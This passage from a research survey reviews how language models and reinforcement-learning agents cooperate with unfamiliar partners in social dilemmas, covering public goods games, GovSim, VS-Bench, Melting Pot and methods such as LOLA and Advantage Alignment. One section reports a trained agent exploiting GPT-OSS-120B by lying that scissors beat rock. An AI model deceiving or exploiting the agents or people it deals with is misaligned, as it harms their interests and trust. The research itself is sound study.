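Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 cooperated naively, giving about 30 of their 40 units to partners who contributed nothing. Some of their later contributions may be arithmetic mistakes, since the prompt did not show the running total. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna stopped giving sooner, as a conditional cooperator should.

GPT-5.6 Luna was also the best at leaving contributions to generous partners. This wasn't harmful exploitation, because the partners would have reached the target anyway and extra contributions would have helped nobody, as with the four altruists who keep the river clean in Clean Up.

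Qwen3-235B showed a different weakness with partners who contributed a fair share. It typically matched their contributions for nine rounds and then contributed nothing in the tenth, so the pool ended at 118. With p at 0.9, it had 22 units left but only a one in ten chance of keeping them, for an expected payoff of 2.2. If it had contributed 2 more units, every player would have been certain to keep 20.

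Mixing models in a group also made cooperation less reliable. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but when one Qwen3-235B player replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. The five Gemini players contributed exactly their share, so the group fell short if the newcomer contributed less than its own. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 players usually reached the target with the same newcomer because they tended to contribute slightly more than their share.

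None of the five models showed robust conditional cooperation. They did respond to their partners. When partners gave a fixed amount, partner type explained 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok 4.20. The size of the risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5 per cent, although risk would have explained half the variation for a player that always chose the best response. The models played optimally in 186 of the 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best choice was the fair share they tended to contribute anyway.

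These were production models of the kind companies might run in large numbers, not the strongest from each developer. The Qwen and Grok versions also ran without extended reasoning. Stronger models might calculate better, but Huynh and colleagues warn that reasoning models have free-ridden more in other public goods games.

### Changing partners and remembering the past

If an agent meets a partner only once, that partner cannot repay its cooperation or punish its defection later. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares fixed partners with shuffled ones. People's cooperation fell from 56.1 per cent with fixed partners to 28.5 per cent with shuffled ones. The largest fall among the models was Gemma's, from 93 to 88 per cent. Qwen cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 per cent.

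A model that ignores whether it will meet its partner again does not account for a main reason to reciprocate. Qwen's perfect record looks like naive cooperation, but tit for tat would produce the same record if no partner ever defected.

The same difficulty affects the results in *The Memory Curse* (2026), which varies how many past rounds a model can see. Without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99.1 per cent of rounds in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it saw one past round and in 25.3 per cent when it saw 80. Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout stayed at or near 100 per cent throughout.

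GPT-OSS-20B's decline is consistent with brittle reciprocity, in which old defections that remain in the record keep prompting new ones. To confirm this, researchers would need to compare the model's responses to the same stranger with and without one early defection in the record. The runs also varied widely. With 40 remembered rounds, the average was 30.5 per cent and the standard deviation was 27.6 points.

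### A greedy newcomer

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports the test closest to the fishing village example. It uses GovSim, a simulation in which language-model agents share a resource that can run out. All but the most powerful models failed to sustain the resource, and even the highest survival rate was below 54 per cent. Once a group had formed a norm of restraint, the researchers added a greedy newcomer that had not seen the group's earlier interactions. Inequality rose, and in some cases cooperation collapsed.

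Rising inequality suggests that the established agents did not take as much as the newcomer, at least at first, which fits naive cooperation better than immediate retaliation. The resource could collapse in either case, because agents that keep holding back may let the newcomer take everything, while agents that easily abandon cooperation may deplete the resource themselves.

Piatti and colleagues also tested a prompt based on universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They claim that it helps agents foresee the long-term effects of their choices and cooperate. The instruction in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) states that the resource will shrink the following month if every agent takes more than a specified amount, which is the sustainable limit. The prompt therefore gives agents the result of a calculation as well as a moral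 principle, and either could cause an improvement.

It also gives no advice about a member who ignores the limit. Suppose a lake holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains each month doubles, up to 100 tons. Five fishers can sustainably take 10 tons each per month. If four of them keep to the limit and a newcomer takes 30, the lake recovers only to 60 tons and the limit falls to 6. If the newcomer takes 30 again, the lake recovers to 12 tons and the limit falls to 1.2. In the third month the newcomer takes everything left, bringing its total catch to 67.2 tons, compared with 17.2 for each of the others.

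The four fishers applied universalization correctly every month, but each time the newcomer's overfishing lowered their own limit. To prevent this, they would have needed a way to exclude or punish the newcomer. A universalization prompt can strengthen cooperation when everyone in the group receives it, but it is more likely to produce naive cooperation when a stranger does not receive it.

### Mixed-motive games in pictures

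*VS-Bench* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models that take images as well as text. Three of its ten games are mixed-motive. Coin Dilemma resembles the Coins game described earlier, Monster Hunt is a kind of stag hunt, and in Battle of the Colors the players' interests partly agree and partly diverge. Scores run from 0 for a random agent to 100 for an ideal one.

| Model | Coin Dilemma | Monster Hunt | Battle of the Colors |
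|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | −0.4 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −9.6 | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.6 | 19.9 | 2.5 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 33.1 | 24.9 | 13.6 |
| InternVL3-78B | 5.0 | −0.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | 19.6 | −0.5 |

OpenAI's o3 had the best average across all ten games, but in Coin Dilemma it did no better than random play. It collected coins skillfully but selfishly, whereas the weaker InternVL3-78B cooperated more and scored slightly higher. In Monster Hunt, Qwen2.5-VL-72B risked hunting with its partner, while reasoning models tended to eat apples safely on their own.

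An agent can predict what its partner will do and still choose badly, so poor prediction alone does not explain the low scores. In a separate test, o3 correctly predicted another player's next move in Coin Dilemma 59 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

VS-Bench gives only weak evidence about cooperation with unfamiliar co-players. Xu and colleagues measured returns in self-play or with conventional game-playing agents, so we cannot use the scores to distinguish naive cooperation from conditional kinds. They also found that telling o3 to be selfish or cooperative changed its behaviour a good deal, so its disposition depends partly on the prompt.

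### Do the models recognise the game?

A model that cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner may have inferred how that partner behaves, or it may have recognised a textbook game and reproduced the standard advice. In the second case, its behaviour may change if the same incentives are presented differently.

Payne and Alloui-Cros tried to make recall less useful. Their matches ended at random times, some opponents moved at random, and models played against other language models whose strategies are not described in textbooks. In a random 10 per cent sample of the models' written explanations, about three quarters referred to the opponent's behaviour or likely strategy. The researchers conclude that the models were reasoning about each match.

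These measures prevent a model from looking up the winning strategy, but the game is still recognizable. The prompt gave the standard payoffs, and some explanations mentioned tit for tat or the Prisoner's Dilemma by name. Gemini's switch to defection in short matches is sensible, but it is also the textbook strategy, so Gemini may have recalled it. GPT-4o mini's cooperation in the same matches is better evidence against recall because it departs from that strategy.

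Huynh and colleagues tested the effect of wording directly. Their usual prompt called the game a collective-risk social dilemma, described the loss as a disaster and included two hints at an equal split. They replaced the name and the moral language with neutral phrases, and in other games stated that only the player's own cash mattered. The table shows average contributions when the risk was zero and any contribution only lost the player money.

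| Model | Usual prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording, own cash stated as the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Removing the game's name made little difference, so the name does not explain the contributions. The models might still have recognised the rules, which come from a well-known experiment with people. In that experiment, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90 per cent and in none when it was 10 per cent.

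Stating the goal had a much larger effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite could evidently work out that contributing was pointless, but had not taken maximising their own cash as the goal. Some apparent failures with strangers may therefore come from prompts that don't specify the goal. Stating it did not make these two models sensitive to the size of the risk, though. Both still contributed about 20 units at a risk of 10 per cent.

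Huynh and colleagues asked the models in separate calls whether contributing the fair share or nothing would earn more on average. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, yet they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk. A questionnaire about social dilemmas would therefore have overestimated how well these models adapt their contributions to risk.

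Concordia sets its games in stories and varies the place, period and number of players. This makes the games harder to recognise, though Reality Show still uses three textbook games. The held-out scenarios were probably new to Gemma 2, which came out a few months before the contest. They are less likely to be new to later models, because the organisers have since published the code and scenarios. Rerunning the contest with a current model would require new scenarios to support the same claim about generalisation.

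The zero-risk games are the most convincing control in these studies because their rules are familiar but the usual answer is wrong. Researchers could do the same with the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the lone defector's payoff falls from 5 to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which the best reply to a cooperator is to cooperate. A model that applies the usual single-round advice to always defect would then earn one point less with each cooperative stranger than it would by cooperating.

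Testers can also generate a new co-player just before a match. Five numbers are enough to define a co-player that remembers one round, as with the agents in *LOQA*. If testers draw those numbers at random, the model cannot have read about that particular player and has to learn how to treat it from its behavior.

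## Training methods that aim at robust conditional cooperation

No agent described so far has been shown to cooperate with reciprocators, limit its losses to exploiters and recover after mistakes, all in the same game. Some researchers have tried to build these behaviours into an agent. Others reward agents for influencing what a partner learns, or train them with a wide variety of partners.

### Switching between two trained policies

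*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, by Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, extends tit for tat to video games. These games have no single action for cooperating, so the agent first has to learn what cooperation looks like. The researchers run self-play twice, once with each player learning from its own points, which produces a defecting policy, and once with both learning from the sum of their points, which produces a cooperative one.

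In the test, the agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps an account of what its partner gains by departing from it. At each step it works out a debit,

D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C),

where s is the state of the game, a is what the partner did, and a_C is what the cooperative policy would have done in its place. Q is the total reward the partner can expect after that action if both players cooperate from then on. The agent estimates D by simulating the game from both actions. When the running total exceeds a threshold T, the agent switches to the defecting policy for k steps. It chooses k so that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, with α above 1. Then it clears the account and cooperates again.

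This example uses the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, with T = 3 and α = 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator gains the partner 2 points, and each round of mutual defection loses it 2. If a tit-for-tat partner makes one mistake, its total debit reaches only 2, which is below T, so both players keep cooperating. The bot that defects in every odd round brings its total to 4 in round three, and the agent defects for the next four rounds. Over ten rounds, the agent earns 21 points and the bot 26. Under the forgiving rule in the earlier example, the agent earned 15 and the bot 40. One drawback is that old debits never expire, so a second honest mistake triggers punishment even if it comes long after the first.

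Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Players cooperate in this Pong by hitting the ball gently back and forth. In the table, "own kind" is an agent's score with a partner of the same type. "Safety" is its score against a defector minus the score a defector would get in its place. "Incentive" is how much more a partner earns by cooperating with the agent than by defecting.

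| Agent | Coins: own kind | Coins: safety | Coins: incentive | Pong: own kind | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Always defecting | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |
| Switching by debit | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |

Only the switching agent makes cooperation the better choice for its partner. Grim trigger does no better than plain defection, even when paired with another grim trigger agent, because it treats any move that its cooperative policy would not have made as a defection, and two cooperative players rarely make exactly the same moves. The debit avoids this problem by comparing outcomes, so a partner who takes a different route to the right coin adds nothing to it.

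The researchers also froze the switching agent and trained a new, selfish agent against it in Coins. The new agent learned to cooperate, whereas a selfish agent trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to take every coin. This is a harder test than playing against a scripted defector, because the new agent could search for weaknesses in the switching agent.

The method requires the agent to see its partner's actions and simulate their consequences. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, drop both requirements. Their agent looks only at its own average reward, and cooperates while this is above

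T = (1 − α) · ρ_CC + α · ρ_CD.

Here ρ_CC is the agent's average reward when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is its average reward when only the agent cooperates, and α, now between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is.

The switching agents played Fishery, a game in which two players fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point, but they swim across and mature into fish worth 3, so a cooperator leaves them for its partner. The agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

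Judging a partner by average payoff can make the agent overreact early in the game and react slowly later, though. With the textbook payoffs and α = 0.05, the threshold is 2.85 points. If a tit-for-tat partner defects by mistake in round three, the agent's average falls to 2. The agent defects, the partner copies it, and the average never recovers, so both keep defecting. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a partner could defect six times in a row before the agent reacted. The full algorithm reduces the early overreaction by setting a separate threshold for each point in the game, based on the lower end of what cooperative pairs earned in simulation.

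Chance causes another problem for agents that watch their own rewards. In a risky version of Pong, an agent that concedes a point loses 2/p points with probability p, so its average loss is still 2. If p were 0.1, a defector could score five times and the agent would still have a 59 per cent chance of losing nothing. In short games of this kind, defectors exploited these agents, but not those that calculated debits.

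Both methods assume that any two cooperative policies work well together, which is false in games with competing conventions. They are also designed for two players. In Clean Up, an agent that switched to a defecting policy would stop cleaning the river, which would hurt the other cleaners as much as the free rider. The test partners mostly came from the same two kinds of training as the agent's own policies, so the results give little evidence about how the methods work with partners that are slow to start cooperating or that take turns.

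### Shaping what the partner learns

LOLA, or learning with opponent-learning awareness, has no built-in rule for reciprocity. Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced it in 2018. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its policy's parameters θ₁ to increase its own expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats its partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the partner is about to learn too. It increases

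V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

The gradient ∇₂V₂ is the direction of change in θ₂ that raises the partner's return fastest, and η is the partner's step size. Since Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can influence what its partner learns by changing its own behaviour.

A small example shows why this can produce reciprocity. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and with probability q after it defects. The partner ignores the past and cooperates with probability y. In a long Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, a small increase in y changes the partner's average score at the rate

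4(p − q) − (1 + q) − 2(p − q)y.

If p equals q, the rate is −(1 + q), so the partner learns to defect. If the agent plays tit for tat, with p = 1 and q = 0, the rate is 3 − 2y, which is always positive, so the partner learns to cooperate. An ordinary learner would lower both p and q, because cooperating lowers its score if y stays the same. A LOLA agent also has a reason to raise p and lower q, since both changes push its partner towards cooperation.

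LOLA learned tit for tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules it out for large networks. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024) introduces a method that achieves a similar effect with less computation. The method assumes that a partner is more likely to choose actions that it expects to bring more reward, so the agent does not have to simulate the partner's next update.

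An action's advantage, A, is how much better it is than the player's average in that situation. Ordinary learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's own advantage at time t with

A*₁(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t),

where the sum covers all earlier steps k, A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the new term. The bracket measures how well the game has gone for the agent so far.

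Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +4 for its partner, and βγ is 0.5. If the bracket is +2, the modified advantage is −1 + 0.5 · 2 · 4 = 3, so the agent becomes more likely to cooperate. If the bracket is −2, the modified advantage is −5, so the agent becomes less likely to cooperate. The formula rewards the agent for helping a partner that has treated it well and for hurting one that has treated it badly.

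In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents trained with Advantage Alignment played a strategy close to tit for tat. In a small version of Coins, they cooperated with copies of themselves and with unconditional cooperators, and unconditional defectors could not exploit them. In a bargaining game, selfishly trained agents exploited agents trained on shared reward, but the Advantage Alignment agents did reasonably well against a player that always claimed as much as it could. Training in that game was unstable, and the researchers used the best version of each agent from its training run.

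Duque and colleagues prove that their extra term has no effect at a Nash equilibrium, and present this as a sign of stability. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, so the method can help agents avoid it during training but cannot move them away from it once they have fully converged to it.

### The Melting Pot result

Duque and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment with Melting Pot's bots, in the seven-player 2022 version of Commons Harvest: Open. They trained five copies of the current agent with two of its past versions, then ran two test scenarios. On their normalized scale, their best agent averaged 1.63, and the best of the other methods averaged 0.94.

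This large lead with bots the agents had never met is weak evidence of reciprocity. The winning agents guarded a patch of apples, ate from it with some restraint and fired at any player who came close. That is sensible with greedy neighbours, but it does not depend on how the approaching player has behaved. Agents trained with a larger β moved between patches and ate only some of the apples in each. They earned the most as a group but did worse in the tests.

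The 1.63 also comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may do much worse. A visitor scenario with careful harvesters would show whether the guards can tell them from careless ones.

In games with more than two players, the extra term also fails to identify which co-player caused the agent's poor rewards, so the agent would have to learn that from something else. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the many-player formula, in which the sum of all the other players' advantages replaces A₂, and the bracket, which measures how the game has gone for the agent, is the same for every co-player. If a free rider in Clean Up makes the agent's recent rewards poor, the extra term favours actions that hurt the group as a whole, including the players who cleaned.

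### Fine-tuning language models to reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, applied Advantage Alignment to language models. They first trained several open models by ordinary reinforcement learning, with each agent rewarded for its own score. Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up playing greedily in each of the three test games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, every model had been more cooperative before this training. The prompt left out the game's name and called the moves A and B, to make it harder for the models to rely on descriptions of the game in their training data.

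The most demanding game was Trust-and-Split, in which two players divide ten coins each round. Each player receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the coins are split in proportion to the claims. Both players then see the hands and claims, so they can detect a lie before the next round.

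Two honest players can give all the coins to whoever values them more and average 50 points each per round. Two greedy players who claim everything get five coins each and average 27.5. The table shows each row agent's average points with each kind of partner.

| Training method | Copy of itself | Cooperators trained on summed reward | Defectors trained on own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | 49.9 | 49.9 | 17.5 |
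| Own reward | 27.5 | 50.6 | 27.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 44.9 | 26.2 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lost little to defectors, while defectors badly exploited the agents trained on summed reward. The Advantage Alignment agents also cooperated fairly well with their own copies. But they earned more from unconditional cooperators than they gave back, 44.9 points to 37.1. The gap was wider in a similar game without messages, 134 to 103.

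These agents had not trained with the cooperators or defectors, so both were unfamiliar partners. The 41.6 comes from each agent playing only its own copy from the same training run, so it doesn't measure cooperation with unfamiliar partners. Two Advantage Alignment agents from separate runs might have developed different ways of sending messages, just as the Hanabi agents developed private conventions.

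Advantage Alignment assumes a partner that responds to rewards, but a scripted defector never changes its behavior. In Trust-and-Split, the learned reciprocity still worked with such a partner because the agent stopped giving when it got nothing back. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent lost only the first round, when it cooperated and the defector did not.

To test agents against a partner that learns, Piche and colleagues froze an agent and trained a new one to earn as much as possible against it. When the frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI running with little reasoning, the learner found ways to exploit it. The learner sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model believed it and asked for fewer coins. When the frozen agent had been trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner learned to cooperate in training runs with eight different seeds.

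This agrees with Lerer and Peysakhovich's result in Coins and is the best evidence that trained reciprocity can withstand a partner that tries to exploit it. However, both learners used ordinary reinforcement learning, which is close to what shaping methods assume. A partner that learns by imitation, or tries to shape the agent in return, might behave differently. Piche and colleagues cite ShapeLLM, another 2025 method, whose agents steered opponents into exploitable patterns of play.

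The training is not yet reliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs that used the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Prompting a model to reciprocate was simpler and worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in the two splitting games.

Piche and colleagues also trained their agents against stored earlier versions of themselves. Without Advantage Alignment's extra term, these agents still became greedy in every game. With the term but without the stored versions, agents in the game without messages earned about 83 points, roughly the greedy score, compared with 111 for the full method. Playing against past versions therefore helped, but did not provide enough variety to produce reciprocity on its own.

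### Learning to identify a partner within one game

Training with a more varied pool of partners may be enough, without any special term for shaping. Weis and colleagues trained agents on 100-round games of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In half the games the partner was another learning agent, and in the other half it was a "tabular" agent, which remembers only the previous round and is defined by five probabilities of cooperating, as in *LOQA*. The researchers drew these probabilities at random for each tabular agent. The learning agents did not know which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the partner's moves.

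The learning agents used a recurrent network that remembered the whole game. Some learned by A2C, a standard method in which each agent maximises its own reward. Others learned by predictive policy improvement, a new method with the following steps:

1. Train a sequence model on recorded games to predict the next observation, reward and action.
2. Before each move, use the model to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action and estimate the action's value, Q.
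3. Choose action a with probability proportional to p(a | x) · exp(β · Q(x, a)), where x is the game so far, p is the model's own prediction of what the agent would do, and β sets how much the estimated value matters.
4. Add the new games to the record and train the model again.

Agents trained by either method with the mixed pool learned to cooperate with other learning agents. The researchers explain this result in stages and test each stage separately.

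The agents first trained only against tabular partners. They learned to identify a partner and switch to the best response during a game, while their network weights stayed fixed. For example, the best response to a partner that always cooperated was to exploit it.

The researchers then froze one of these adaptive agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means rewarding a partner's cooperation just enough to make it worthwhile while keeping most of the benefit. In this version of the game, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2. Suppose an extorter cooperates two thirds of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 1 point and gains 2/3 · 2 = 4/3 points on average in the next round. An adaptive partner therefore cooperates every time and earns 1/3 of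 a point per round, while the extorter earns 4/3.

In the experiment, the new agent earned about 0.9 points per round when trained by predictive policy improvement and about 1.25 when trained by A2C. Mutual cooperation would have given each player 1 point. The frozen agent's ability to adapt had made it easy to exploit.

When two extorters train against each other, each offers the other this unequal bargain. Each gets back 4/3 of a point for every point it gives up by cooperating, so each learns to cooperate more. In the experiment, both became more cooperative during a game, and changes to their weights made them more cooperative from one game to the next. The A2C agents were less stable at this stage, and some later fell back into mutual defection.

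Two ablations, experiments that remove one part of the method, support this account:

- **No tabular partners:** These agents, as mentioned earlier, ended in mutual defection. They had little need to learn how to identify a partner and respond to it.
- **Partner's identity given:** Agents also ended in mutual defection when they were told at the start whether the partner was a learner and, if not, its five probabilities. They could use one policy for each kind of partner, so training with other learners became much like ordinary self-play.

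The second result is more surprising because these agents met just as many kinds of partner and had more information about them. A variety of partners therefore led to cooperation only when the agents had to learn about them by playing.

This does not make the agents cooperate with strangers in general. Early in mixed training, they mostly defected once they had identified a tabular partner that did not play something like tit for tat. The random pool encourages defection because few of its members reward cooperation. In a simplified case, partners look only at the agent's last move and cooperate with probability p after cooperation and q after defection. Cooperating with them earns the agent more than defecting only if 2(p − q) is greater than 1, which is true of one in eight random pairs of p and q. A pool with more reciprocators would give agents more reason to start by cooperating.

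### Modelling partners in Melting Pot

*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* also combines varied partners with a way to identify them, but in larger games. Its method, MRDG, draws training partners from a pool of earlier policies. The agent also stores what other players did in past situations. When it meets a new player, it looks up the most similar situations and uses the most common action as its guess about that player. A second network turns these guesses into some of the weights of the agent's policy, so the policy changes depending on the other players.

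The researchers tested MRDG on one scenario from each of six Melting Pot games, with four training runs. The strongest alternative was RPM, which also trains agents with a store of their past policies.

| | Clean Up | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRDG | 233 | 12.3 | 14.6 |
| RPM | 152 | 9.8 | 13.7 |
| MRDG without the varied pool | not reported | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| MRDG without generated weights | not reported | 6.7 | 7.0 |

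The pool made a large difference in Stag Hunt and a smaller one in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where generating weights for the current partners mattered more. This fits Weis and colleagues' finding that variety is most useful to an agent that can respond to it.

The scores measure the agents' rewards, though, not how they treated their co-players. The agents could have scored 233 in Clean Up by cooperating or by free riding on bots that clean, as the selfish agents did in 2021. The bots' returns would help settle this, as would comparing how the same agent treats a cleaner and a free rider.

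### What counts as a stranger after varied training

Training an agent with more kinds of partner prepares it better but leaves fewer unfamiliar kinds to test it with. If the training pool contains tit for tat, defectors and grim reciprocators, a test with those bots measures what the agent has practised.

Weis and colleagues tested their adaptive agents against particular fixed strategies, all from the same five-number family as the training partners. The training partners' numbers were random, so an agent is unlikely to have met exact tit for tat, but about one draw in 3,000 is within 0.2 of it on all five numbers. An agent trained by predictive policy improvement played roughly 300,000 games against tabular partners in the mixed pool, so it would have met about 100 partners that close to tit for tat. Success with tit for tat therefore shows that the agent can handle new strategies from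 a family it has trained on heavily.

An agent trained on tabular agents could misjudge a partner from outside that family, such as a bot that defects for ten rounds and then plays tit for tat. Every tabular agent responds to a given outcome with a fixed probability of cooperating, so the trained agent has good reason to expect more defection after seeing ten in a row. If it started out treating all probabilities as equally likely, then after ten defections following the same outcome it would estimate the chance of cooperation at 1 in 12. It would probably give up on cooperating just as the bot became willing to cooperate. Its inference would be correct for the training pool but wrong for this bot, and the result would look like brittle reciprocity.

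If a company knows which agents its own will meet, and those agents stay the same, it is reasonable to use varied training to cover those cases. The claim that an agent can deal with strangers is stronger, and supporting it requires testing the agent with partners that differ from the training pool in a way the researchers can state.

| Held-out co-players | What success would show | What it would leave open |
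|---|---|---|
| New random draws from the training pool | The agent has learned a family of partners and has not memorised individuals | Partners outside the family |
| A region of the family left out of training, such as all strong reciprocators | It can extend what it knows to new habits | Partners that follow a different kind of rule |
| Rules of another form, such as slow starters or tit for two tats | It does not rely on how the pool was generated | Behaviour that no designer imagined |
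| Agents that other groups trained for their own purposes | It can handle habits that nobody chose for the test | Partners that set out to exploit it |
| Exploiters trained against the frozen agent | It can withstand a search for its weaknesses | A longer or cleverer search |

By this standard, Weis and colleagues' checks are in the first row. The Melting Pot bots that Duque and colleagues used come closest to the third row, because designers built them separately from the agents' training partners. Piche and colleagues' learners are in the last row. This last test is the hardest to contaminate, because the exploiter does not exist until the agent has finished training. But the test searches for ways to exploit the agent, so it may miss cooperative strangers that the agent would wrongly reject.

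A fair held-out set would therefore need both exploiters and partners that are willing to cooperate but whose behaviour is hard to interpret. Researchers could measure how new each test partner is by recording the best response to every training partner and playing those responses against the test partner. If any of these responses earns nearly the highest possible return, an agent could succeed by recognising a familiar type. Otherwise, a good score requires behaviour that the agent did not simply practise in training.

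The researchers would also have to choose training runs and settings without looking at the test results. Otherwise the held-out partners influence which agent is selected, even if no agent trains with them, as happens when researchers pick the best of ten runs by test score. A fairer report would choose the run by its score with a separate set of partners, or give the results of all ten.
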